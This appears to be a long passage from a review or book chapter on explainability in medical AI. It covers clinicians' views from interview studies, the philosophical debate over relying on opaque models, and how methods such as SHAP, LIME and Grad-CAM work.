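Pathologists in the United States gave similar answers, although they were seeing their system for the first time. For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai, Samantha Winter and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides why the model had reached a particular result, the pathologists wanted to know its general strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do best, and its "point of view", such as whether it tended to grade cancers as more or less severe than others would. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions. A pathologist who knows that a colleague grades severely can allow for that without hearing the reasons each time.

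These requests were hard to meet. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team tried to write an introduction to the assistant for its users. Pathologists wanted to know how well it handled particular difficulties, such as crushed tissue, but the developers could not tell them because nobody had labelled the images for these. Each engineer knew some of the model's quirks, but nobody had collected them. For example, the model would divide a single gland in two and mark only half of it as cancerous, a mistake no pathologist would make.

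The wording of the questions mattered too. When the team asked an engineer on another project what information a model used, the engineer answered "images and metadata". The team then asked what a doctor would normally take into account that the model did not, and the engineer mentioned the progression of the disease over time, an answer a physician can act on.

Some of what the pathologists asked for was therefore missing evidence, which no disclosure rule could have supplied.

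### Do they want reasons for a single case?

Studies disagree most about this. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, psychologists valued such reasons highly. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine members of a screening team at a Danish online clinic while they tried a model on invented patients. The model uses questionnaire answers to predict which of four treatments suits a patient (for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia). Its screen lists the answers and scores that count for and against each treatment. It also plots how much the prediction varies over 100 runs of the model, each with a random part switched off. The narrower the shape on the plot, the less the predictions vary.

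One invented patient was afraid of bridges and heights but scored low on every questionnaire. Several psychologists found the case puzzling until the software's output pointed them to a phobia. The list of reasons showed that the patient had answered yes when asked about having a phobia, which one psychologist admitted missing. The reason was useful because it led the psychologist to a fact in the record that they could check.

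The psychologists also wanted evidence that the model was valid, which the interviewers had not given them. The model could not read what patients had written in their own words, and all five psychologists thought this was a serious weakness. They would let it send clear cases on to an interview, but would not let it turn anyone away.

The evidence from reviews and surveys is mixed. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a 2025 review, reports that health professionals cared most about explanations given after an output, which 14 of its 16 articles on explainability discussed. Only three discussed the preprocessing stage, which comes before the model runs. These figures count articles that raise a subject, and researchers who set out to study explanations will naturally ask about them, so the apparent contradiction with Desmoulin may not be real. In *Clinician perspectives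 on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, interviewers left the subject open, and only three of 20 clinicians spontaneously showed interest in formal explanation methods such as rankings of the most important inputs. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes workshops in Geneva's university hospitals where participants from mixed backgrounds sorted cards by importance. Of these participants, 68% rated an explanation of the determining factors as essential, and the same share said this of documentation of the training data. The right to ask for human review came first, at 84%.

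The disagreement depends partly on the decision being made. A nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw less need for a complex explanation when software assigns a patient to a bed than when it diagnoses pneumonia in a patient who might have another lung disease. Another nurse thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians facing straightforward decisions valued AI only if it reinforced the guidelines they already trusted. They saw more potential for it in unusual cases, but doubted that it could take everything relevant into account in those cases.

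The type of model probably matters as well. The Danish psychologists read questionnaire scores every day, so a list of scores gave them reasons they could readily understand. A pathologist shown which pixels influenced a grade would have to work out what the pixels meant. Timing may also matter. People new to a system want to know what sort of advice to expect from it, and may want reasons later, when its advice surprises them.

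Physicians have legal reasons for wanting information, too. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, showed ten American physicians, most of them still in training, a mock system that recommended drug doses. The physicians doubted that its data could capture a bedside examination, reflect the variety of patients, keep up with changing guidelines or avoid data-entry errors in medical records. One worried about having to document rejecting a recommendation, because a lawyer might later ask why. Another said that if the system's reasoning left out a known risk of a drug, the omission would cast doubt on everything else on the screen.

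The physicians looked for support for the recommendation not only in the box labelled "explanation" but also in the patient's record and in clinical references they already trusted. Nine of the ten would have looked at the recommendation last, after forming their own judgment. Most said they would disregard it completely if it conflicted with their own view, since following it might expose them to liability.

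### Three radiology departments and a police force

What people tell an interviewer about an imagined system may differ from what they do at work. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital, and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had an AI tool that relied on neural networks, had good published test results and did not explain its results. In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, and the two differed most of the time.

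The chest radiologists, who were looking for lung cancer, used their tool's results. It circled possible nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, on CT scans. When it circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, compared older scans and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to tell a nodule, which ends abruptly, from a blood vessel, which continues from slice to slice. Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking "AI interrogation practices". One radiologist investigated three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another, finding that the tool was down, asked a technician for its results and put the case aside to wait for them.

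The breast radiologists mostly dismissed their tool's results after a brief look. They each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent under three minutes on a case. The tool marked many spots that they had already judged harmless, and they could not see why it marked one calcium deposit and ignored another that looked identical. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They also kept their own suspicions when the tool marked nothing. One radiologist called a patient back for more images of an area that the tool had not marked, and a colleague then judged it benign. The tool may have been right, but nobody could be sure without long-term follow-up.

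In the children's department, radiologists estimated the maturity of a child's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with standard pictures in a textbook, one for each year of age. They had been enthusiastic about their AI tool, but it gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which is more precise than the textbook allows, and they had no way to tell where the extra months came from. When one radiologist estimated an age of eight or nine and the tool gave nearly ten, the radiologist checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept the original estimate. Software could have produced maps of the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the tool's results, but the hospital had not installed it.

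All three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why only the chest radiologists used theirs. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three other factors: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine (a CT scan has hundreds of views, while a hand X-ray has one). The departments differed on all three factors, so the study cannot show which mattered most.

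The chest radiologists never learned why their tool had circled a spot, so they looked for medical reasons to agree or disagree with the tool. This approach requires other evidence to check, and it takes time, which hospitals often expect AI to save.

Police in the Netherlands relied on intermediaries instead. In *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva (2022) followed the introduction of a crime prediction system there for 31 months. At first, intelligence officers simply passed the system's predictions on to police managers. Later they began to interpret the predictions, although they could not see how the system had produced them, and eventually they replaced predictions with their own judgments. The managers could see no more of the system than the officers could. If a hospital asks a data specialist to interpret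 a model for physicians, the physicians could likewise mistake the specialist's advice for the model's.

### What they ask for and what helps them decide

None of this shows that giving experts what they ask for would improve their decisions. Interviews mostly measure what people want and whether they trust a system, and trust can grow for poor reasons. One of the Danish psychologists told Kelly and colleagues, "I trust it more because I agree with it", but added that the system and the psychologist might both be wrong.

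Advice can improve a decision only when it differs from what the expert would have done without it. Suppose a physician is right in 80 of 100 cases and ignores the model whenever it disagrees, as most of those interviewed by Mansi and Riedl said they would. The physician will still be right in 80 cases, even if the model is right in 95. Agreement may make the physician more confident, but it doesn't change the diagnosis. The chest radiologists were at least open to correction by their tool, but Lebovitz and colleagues had no data on patients' outcomes, so nobody knows whether the chest radiologists' diagnoses improved more than those of the other departments.

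*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), came closer to measuring decisions. Child welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate with the help of a risk score that software calculates from county records. The study used a technical fault that had made the software display some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was incorrect, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did this without an explanation of the score, presumably because they had other information about the family. Scores that are wrong because of faulty inputs may be easier to notice than the model's ordinary mistakes, so the result may not carry over to a system that is working as designed.

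Cai and colleagues report that pathologists asked about the assistant's strengths and weaknesses, but the usual performance figures did not help them because they did not know how their own performance compared. The developers found that pathologists tended to grade some of the mildest cancers one step too high, and that the model made this error less often. They therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two lowest grades to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if it chose the lowest.

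Twenty pathologists then graded biopsies with and without the assistant, and 17 completed a survey afterwards. When asked what they remembered from the introduction, nine of the 17 mentioned this advice. With the assistant, these nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without it, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, a difference small enough to be chance. The comparison was not planned in advance, and the nine may have done better with the assistant because they paid more attention to it in general, rather than because of the advice. Controlled experiments that assign information to users at random can separate these possibilities.

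## Must a doctor understand a model before relying on it?

The chest radiologists in the American hospital never learned why their tool circled a spot, but they could check the spot on the neighbouring slices of the scan. Other physicians have nothing similar to check. If a model predicts that a patient's cancer is likely to return, nobody may know for years whether the prediction was right. Philosophers and medical ethicists disagree about whether a physician in that position may rely on an opaque model. The argument that they may not runs as follows:

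1. A physician may act only on a justified belief about what will help the patient.
2. The output of an opaque model gives the physician no reason that they can assess.
3. A record of accuracy does not make up for the missing reason.
4. So a physician who relies on an opaque model acts without justification.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two sides. On the Explanation View, physicians are justified in using an opaque model's output only if they are offered a post hoc explanation of why the model produced it. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed the kind of testing that drugs and medical devices go through. The two sides mostly disagree about whether accuracy is enough, but the other premises also rest on important assumptions.

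### Acting on a justified belief

The argument for requiring a justified belief is that a physician who guesses correctly has still gambled with somebody else's health. Even defenders of opaque models accept this. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) write that a physician is not morally justified in giving a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to benefit the patient.

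The main objection is that physicians often have to act before anyone has such knowledge. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) gives an example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Many hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. The alternatives were hearsay and unreviewed studies, so using the model was arguably no riskier than not using it. Eight months later, physicians understood the disease much better, and both the virus and the patients had changed. Theunissen and Browning argue that hospitals could by then no longer justify relying on the model without a test.

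The premise holds if it requires only the belief that relying on the model is better than the available alternatives. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) take this position in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, arguing that a physician may use a system that is more accurate than any other available tool, even if the framework behind it later proves wrong. But on this reading, a physician who ignores a good model also needs a justification.

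A doctor can have a justified belief about a patient's condition and still not know what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. To be safe, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the algorithm's result, and no explanation of it would determine which risk they should accept.

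### Reasons inside the model and outside it

The premise that an opaque output gives the physician no reasoning to assess rests on a comparison with colleagues. A physician can ask a consultant why they suspect pneumonia and hold them responsible for the answer. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen makes a related point about scientists, who depend on one another's work through trust between people who can take responsibility for what they do. An AI application cannot take responsibility, so scientists can rely on it but cannot trust it in this sense, and if it is opaque, they rely on it blindly.

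Opponents reply that this premise confuses the reasons for an output with the reasons to rely on it. A physician may have good reasons to rely on an output without knowing why the model produced it. Theunissen and Browning discuss a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. A dermatologist knows that melanoma is usually detected by its appearance and that the model learned from images of skin. They may also know that most of those images showed light skin, which makes the model less reliable on dark skin. They can use this information to decide when to use the model, even though it doesn't explain any single output. Dermatologists would defend their own judgment in much the same way, by describing their training and the kinds of skin they know best.

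Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, distinguish explaining how a system reaches its conclusions in general from explaining a particular result. Physicians have the first kind of explanation for a blood test, because the chemistry is known, but not the second. Amann and colleagues consider it an advantage of AI systems that they can usually offer both. But physicians rely on blood tests every day without an explanation of each result, so the lack of one cannot by itself make reliance unjustified. The comparison is weaker for the general kind of explanation, because nobody can explain how a deep network turns an X-ray into a score the way chemists can explain how a blood test works.

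Durán and Jongsma also doubt that a post hoc explanation would supply the missing reason. If a second algorithm draws a heat map to show which parts of an X-ray raised the model's score, the physician needs a reason to believe that the map reflects what the model did. If that reason is that the mapping method proved accurate in tests, the physician is relying on a test record, and could have relied on the model's own test record instead. This objection does not apply to an inherently interpretable model, because the physician can follow the actual calculation.

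Holm answers that a simplified account can still explain something. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is false of every real gas, but it helps people understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire. An approximate model of a neural network might help in the same way. Holm accepts that explanation methods would first have to meet the standards that scientists apply to idealised models. Testing is needed to establish whether current methods faithfully describe what a model did. If explanations must pass tests before physicians may believe them, they depend on validation too.

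### Why accuracy might not be enough

Amann and colleagues give the most practical defence of the premise about accuracy. Even a well-tested system makes random mistakes, caused by noise or recording errors in the data, and systematic ones, which affect patients who differ from those in the training data. An accuracy figure describes a group of patients, but the physician has to decide about one. If an explanation shows that the model gave weight to something medically irrelevant, the physician has a reason to disregard the output.

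Amann and colleagues add two qualifications. They say explanations will mostly help with systematic errors, since random ones are much harder to identify. In discussing the law, they also write that performance is sufficient only where an explanation is impossible. This second claim is weaker than the premise, which allows no exceptions, because it requires explanations only where they are possible.

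A more theoretical defence concerns knowledge. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) consider a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. They argue that even if the system is reliable, the doctor has evidence that it is, and the prediction is true, the doctor does not know that the prediction is true. Their reason is that AI systems can malfunction, the doctor cannot check whether this output is correct, and the stakes are high, so the doctor is lucky to have a true belief, much like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock.

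Their argument uses a version of philosophers' safety condition, which says roughly that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Their version, called Safety*, considers how easily the belief could be false from the doctor's own perspective, since a broken system may look exactly the same on the screen as a working one.

Even if this is right about knowledge, it may not settle what the doctor should do. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of ten million has excellent evidence that it will lose. Many philosophers deny that this person *knows* it will lose, but it is still reasonable for them to plan on losing. Physicians also routinely act on probabilities. The argument that opacity deprives doctors of knowledge therefore supports a ban on opaque models only if acting on a prediction requires knowing it to be true, and the premise about action required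 only justified belief. The argument does give hospitals a reason to reduce the role of luck, for instance by checking regularly that the system is working and by looking for a second source of evidence when a mistake would be grave.

### Lithium, aspirin and reliabilism

The best-known objection to requiring explanations comes from the philosopher Alex London, and Freyer and colleagues, who call it the double standard argument, trace it to 2019. London argues that physicians have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work, so it would be inconsistent to demand more of a model. Lithium, for example, stabilises mood, but its mechanism remains uncertain. Pierce and colleagues add the example of citrus fruit, which protected sailors from scurvy long before anyone knew why.

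London also argues that explanations can do harm. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes London's example of surgeons who long preferred to remove the whole breast and surrounding tissue of patients with cancer. They believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, which clinical trials later showed to be false. Pierce and colleagues give a similar example from kidney medicine, where physicians also had a convincing explanation but no good test of it. Dopamine increases the flow of urine, so physicians used it to prevent acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Trials then linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

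One reply is that physicians who prescribe lithium do know the reasons for their own decision. They might decide against the drug for a patient whose age or ethnicity was rare among the trial participants. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a physician can compare the patient with a model's training data in the same way. This answer is good only if somebody has told the physician who was in the training data, and the emergency physician with the score of 0.82 did not know that.

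Durán and Jongsma offer a theory of why a test record can justify belief. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Their version, computational reliabilism, applies this to algorithms. Let *T* mean that a system's next results are trustworthy, *R* that a reliable process produces them, and *L* that the system is unreliable and its earlier results were right by luck. The theory relies on the inequality

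*P*(*T* | *R*) > *P*(*T* | *L*)

In words, trustworthy results are more likely from a reliable system than from one that has merely been lucky. This is hard to dispute, but it does not say how anyone can tell which kind of system they have. For that, Durán and Jongsma use four indicators, taken from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation compare the system's results with known solutions and with real-world data.
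- Robustness analysis checks whether a result depends on some quirk of the model.
- A history of use shows where similar systems have succeeded or failed.
- Expert knowledge covers the judgment of specialists who evaluate the system and its results.

They would add transparency as a further indicator, and at one point call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. This fits poorly with their main claim that reliabilism does not require transparency. The theory also sets no minimum level of reliability, so a hospital still has to decide how often a model may be wrong.

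Pierce and colleagues combine the two sides by distinguishing current patients from future ones. Accuracy is usually sufficient for treating a current patient. To help future patients, researchers need to understand causes, because a model built on associations alone may fail when circumstances change. The duty to seek explanations therefore falls mainly on medicine as a whole.

### Does a test result travel?

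Blackman and Veerapen quote a reply that weakens the comparison with drugs: physicians can often apply the results of a drug trial outside the trial, while a model's performance can drop sharply in another hospital in the same city. A model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, did better than expert ophthalmologists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge the problem themselves, noting that Watson for Oncology, a cancer treatment system, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

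A model's test record can also stop applying over time. Pierce and colleagues cite the observation that aspirin works as it always has, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. When developers update a model to correct for dataset shift, as Hatherley describes, the earlier test results are for a different model.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that these are problems with a model's quality and training data, and that people can find them by examining how the developer built and tested it. Explaining an output does not guarantee that the model will work elsewhere, since a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. They are largely right, as heat maps would not have fixed the poor lighting in Thailand.

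But their answer also changes what the Validation View requires. A drug company can run a few large trials and sell the drug in many countries, whereas a model's accuracy at one hospital may not carry over to the next. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues tested in Indiana did much worse there than at its training hospitals. To justify reliance by accuracy, a hospital needs recent evidence that the version it now uses is accurate on patients like its own. Many hospitals lack that evidence, so their physicians cannot appeal to the Validation View.

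Amann and colleagues point out that explanations can show developers that a model has learned to recognise a particular X-ray machine rather than a disease, before the model is used at another hospital. This is a reason for developers to use explanation methods, but it doesn't show that a physician needs an explanation for every patient.

### When doctor and model disagree

Defenders of the Explanation View think the hardest case for their opponents is one in which the physician and the model disagree. Suppose a physician reads an X-ray as clear and the model classifies it as pneumonia. The model cannot explain its output, and the physician may be unable to say more than that the lungs look normal. Amann and colleagues, drawing on work by Thomas Grote, describe this as a question of epistemic authority, meaning whose judgment should count as the better guide to the truth. They fear that physicians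 will practise "defensive medicine" and follow the machine to avoid blame. Johns Hopkins Medicine (2023) reports a related worry that a physician who consults an AI tool and then rejects its advice may face legal risks if something goes wrong.

A record of accuracy is more helpful here than it may seem. Suppose the model is right with probability *m* and the physician with probability *d* on a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the model is

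*m*(1 − *d*) / [*m*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *m*)]

Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a physician in 80%, each case has two possible answers, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right about 69% of the time (0.18/0.26), so the physician has a reason to lean towards its answer even without an explanation. If the two are equally accurate, the figure is 50%, and the test record doesn't help the physician choose between them.

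Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, whose argument Freyer and colleagues summarise, propose asking another physician for a second opinion. This does not require anyone to explain the model. Under the same assumptions, suppose the second physician is also right in 80% of cases and judges independently. If the two physicians agree, the probability that the model is right falls from 69% to 36%. If the second physician agrees with the model instead, it rises to 90%. The actual changes would be smaller because real errors are seldom independent. For example, two radiologists trained in the same way may overlook the same faint shadow.

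Averages leave out the special features of a case. The physician may know that the shadow on the X-ray is a scar from an old operation, which the model has no record of. On such patients the physician is right far more often than 80% of the time, and should overrule the model. An explanation could help by showing that the model was responding to the scar. In later work, Kempt and colleagues argue that physicians must take a beneficial system's advice into account but may responsibly disagree with it if they give reasons. A physician who knows about the scar can give a reason, but one who only has a feeling that the lungs look normal cannot. The second physician's difficulty is partly that the model is opaque and partly that they can't explain their own judgment.

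Blackman and Veerapen compare an opaque model to a clinical practice guideline. They report that about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and that physicians still use guidelines, though not blindly. The comparison is imperfect because guidelines usually state their reasons, however weak, so a physician can see whether those reasons apply to the patient.

### What the institution owes the physician

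Theunissen and Browning argue that the institutions that design and deploy a system owe physicians an *institutional explanation*, an account of why physicians should rely on the system in their own practice. It covers what the designers wanted the system to do, how they worked with medical staff, how they tested it in real conditions, which patients it may not suit, and when its next audit is due. Theunissen and Browning reject the demand for post hoc explanations, but they also deny that an accuracy score is enough.

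In a well-known case, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Physicians found this absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. As London pointed out, the prediction was accurate. Hospitals treated patients with asthma faster and more intensively, and with that treatment fewer of them died. The network predicted the risk of death under usual care, while the physicians assumed it predicted how dangerous the disease would be without special care. A physician who sent a patient with asthma home because of the low predicted risk would have withheld the treatment that made the risk low.

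Theunissen and Browning doubt that a post hoc explanation would have cleared up the confusion, because it would have listed asthma as an important factor, which was true but would have left the physicians as puzzled as before. This seems to slightly understate the value of explanations, since a line reading "asthma: lowers risk" would at least alert a physician who had not noticed anything odd. But it would not tell them what the score meant, which the developers could have explained in one sentence about usual care.

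Pierce and colleagues show how often that kind of information is missing. They call for *semantic transparency*, meaning clear and stable definitions of the terms a system uses. A review they cite found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury among models built to predict it. Most of these models claimed to use the same international definition, but most interpretations of it left out urine output, the strongest predictor of how patients with the condition will fare. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured, estimated or ideal weight. A physician who sees a warning of kidney injury may therefore not know which condition the model is predicting, however accurate it is.

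An institutional explanation also gives physicians information they can pass on to patients. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend of one of them who had been through gruelling chemotherapy. Her medical team pressed her to have another round, telling her that an AI system predicted a lower chance of recurrence if she did. The team could not say how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable on or when it had last been evaluated. This is one patient's anecdote, but answering those questions would not have required understanding the model's inner workings.

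This middle position has two difficulties. First, a physician usually has to take the institution's word for what it reports, and a company selling a model has an interest in describing its tests favourably. Theunissen and Browning compare the trust they have in mind to patients' trust in medicine, which rests on long training, licensing and oversight by other physicians. Medical AI companies have not yet earned that kind of trust, so someone independent would have to check their claims. Second, even an honest account describes the system in general. It can identify groups of patients for whom the model does badly, but not a random error in the case of a patient from a group the model usually handles well.

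### How opinion divides

In one of two systematic reviews of the arguments, Freyer and colleagues found 44 papers published between 2016 and 2024 that took a position on whether medical decision support must be explainable to be ethically acceptable. Seventeen supported a general requirement, and three of these accepted only inherently interpretable models. The other 27 opposed a general requirement, though ten of them argued that the need for explanations depends on the circumstances, such as how much is at risk and whether any alternative exists.

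Blackman and Veerapen analysed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They conclude that the arguments so far do not show that explanations are necessary when a physician makes the decision, although there are compelling objections to opaque systems that decide on their own. In their view, many who want to require explanations confuse these two situations or assume that the physician would rely on the model alone.

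The two reviews are not independent, since both cover several of the same papers, including those by Amann and colleagues, Holm, London, and Durán and Jongsma. A count of papers also can't show which arguments are sound. It is more informative that, according to Freyer and colleagues, many opponents of a general requirement still want statistical validation and openness about a system's risks, training data or intended use. Freyer and colleagues suggest that the two sides might be closer than the totals imply if papers defined their terms more precisely.

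### Two equally accurate models

Suppose a hospital can choose between two pneumonia models that are each right for 90 of every 100 local patients. One is a deep network, and the other is a short calculation that a physician can follow.

On the Explanation View, the physician may use the network only with an added explanation. On the Validation View, either model is acceptable, but even a supporter of this view has reason to choose the short calculation. London objects to insisting on simple models because less accurate tools miss diseases and harm patients, but here the simple model loses no accuracy. The physician might notice that the calculation leaves out an important fact about the patient, and the hospital could find and repair a fault more easily. Amann and colleagues have good grounds for claiming a duty to reduce opacity where possible. But if the hospital could get only the network,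 these advantages of the calculation would not be a reason to refuse it, because its 90% accuracy would be worth just as much as before.

Blackman and Veerapen quote a variation on this case about blame. Two physicians each rely on a model that had passed its tests, and in both cases the same kind of faulty reasoning in the model harms a patient. The only difference is that one model was interpretable. If we hold the two physicians accountable to different degrees, then interpretability matters to accountability. It probably does, since a physician who could have read the faulty reasoning and did not bother seems more at fault. Opacity would then reduce the blame on the individual physician, and more of the responsibility would rest with whoever chose and tested the model.

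How often hospitals face such an easy choice is disputed. Blackman and Veerapen argue that the best interpretable model can never be more accurate than the best model of any kind, because interpretable models are a subset of all models. This is true, but the two could be equally accurate, and the argument doesn't apply to the models developers actually build.

### An opaque model that outperforms the doctor

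Now suppose that the opaque model is right for 900 of every 1,000 patients and the physician for 800, with independent errors as before. They disagree about 260 patients, and the model is right about 180 of these and the physician about 80. A physician who refuses to use the model until someone explains it will therefore misdiagnose 100 more patients than one who always defers to it. Requiring explanations would do serious harm in this case, which is the strongest point in favour of the Validation View.

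Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, accept that if a model outperforms physicians, they have an obligation, other things being equal, to align their judgments with it. A general practitioner who cannot interpret a brain scan ought to adopt the opinion of a specialist who can, and a model that outperforms the specialist should be treated as the better expert. They cite a system for referring patients with eye disease that made errors in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists in the study. The gap between the system and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also see patients' histories and notes, as they would at work. So a physician should check that a model's advantage holds under normal working conditions before deferring to it.

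Always deferring isn't the best possible policy either. A physician who could pick out the 80 disagreements in which the model is wrong, and overruled it only in those, would be right about 980 patients. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overruling the model improves results only when the physician is right more than half the times they do it. Experiments, rather than arguments about justification, are needed to find out whether explanations help physicians choose those cases.

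Bjerring and Busch nevertheless think that deferring to an opaque system conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which physician and patient share information and decide together. In their example, which Holm also uses, such a system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. It lists the side effects but doesn't explain why this treatment is more likely to succeed than the others. Holm argues that the system's accuracy might justify the physician in believing the ranking, but is not enough for a decision that belongs partly to the patient. Holm's defence of the Explanation View therefore covers only decisions that physician and patient share, so physicians could still defer to a validated system in other cases.

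Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem in such cases is the lack of choice rather than the opacity. A system could present several suitable treatments with their risks, and the physician could discuss these with the patient without being able to explain the algorithm. Much of what the woman needs to know seems to be of this kind, such as how patients like her fared with each treatment and whether "success" in the ranking means living longer or living with less pain. If it means living longer and she cares more about avoiding major surgery, she can reject the recommendation even if the model is right. But if she asks what about *her* cancer makes the larger operation better, the physician could answer only with an explanation of the individual output or by finding the reason independently.

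## Explanation methods and whether they report what the model did

Most explanations of a single output come from a second calculation run after the model has finished. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, contrasts these post hoc methods with models that people can follow by design, such as decision trees and linear formulas. Post hoc methods calculate quite different things, and a physician who doesn't know which one produced a display can easily overinterpret it.

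### Dividing the credit among inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. One widely used version, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally.

Suppose a model looks for two signs of pneumonia, fever and an infiltrate (a dense patch in the lung on an X-ray). It gives a score of 10% to a patient with neither sign, 20% for fever alone, 50% for an infiltrate alone and 80% for both. For a patient with both signs, the score has risen by 70 points. How much of that rise belongs to the fever depends on which sign we add first, so Shapley's rule takes the average over the possible orders:

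| Order | Fever adds | Infiltrate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| Infiltrate first | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Average | 20 | 50 |

The two shares sum to 70, the whole rise. With *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only the inputs in the set *S*, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. Twenty inputs can form more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the result from a sample. It also has to decide what "without fever" means, since most models cannot run with an input missing. The usual solution is to fill the gap with values from other patients. For their SHAP maps of chest X-rays, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at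 a new hospital?*, used 50 random X-rays from the training hospital. A different set of comparison patients would have given different shares.

The physician now knows that the infiltrate counted for more than the fever. But the shares would still be 20 and 50 if the patient turned out to have heart failure, because they describe the score, not whether it is right. They don't identify causes either. Pneumonia causes fever, so paracetamol that brought the patient's temperature back to normal would cut the score from 80% to 50% without treating the infection.

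### Probing the model around one case

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The best-known method, LIME, begins by dividing an X-ray into patches. It makes many copies of the image (1,000 in the study by Chapagai and colleagues), blacks out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

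score ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *wₘzₘ*

Here *z*₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and *w*₁ is that patch's share of the credit. Real X-rays don't have blacked-out patches, so the formula partly reflects how the model behaves on images unlike any it was trained on.

Saliency maps, also called heat maps, colour the parts of an image that influenced the score. The simplest kind measures how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a common method in medical imaging, instead uses the output of a layer near the end of the network. In one network that Chapagai and colleagues trained, that output consists of 1,024 grids of 10 × 10 cells, and each grid responds to some pattern in the X-ray. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score depends on each grid, multiplies the grid by that weight, adds the weighted grids, sets negative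 cells to zero and stretches the result over the X-ray. Each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, so the smooth edges of the coloured area come from the stretching, not from the edges of a lesion.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. If the software flags pneumonia at scores above 60%, it could show the physician either that the score would have been 50% without the fever or that it would have been 20% without the infiltrate, both too low for a flag. Both statements are true, and the designer has to choose which one to display. Counterfactuals for images are harder to produce because another model has to generate the altered X-ray, and it may change more than the intended feature.

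### Past cases, training cases and written reasons

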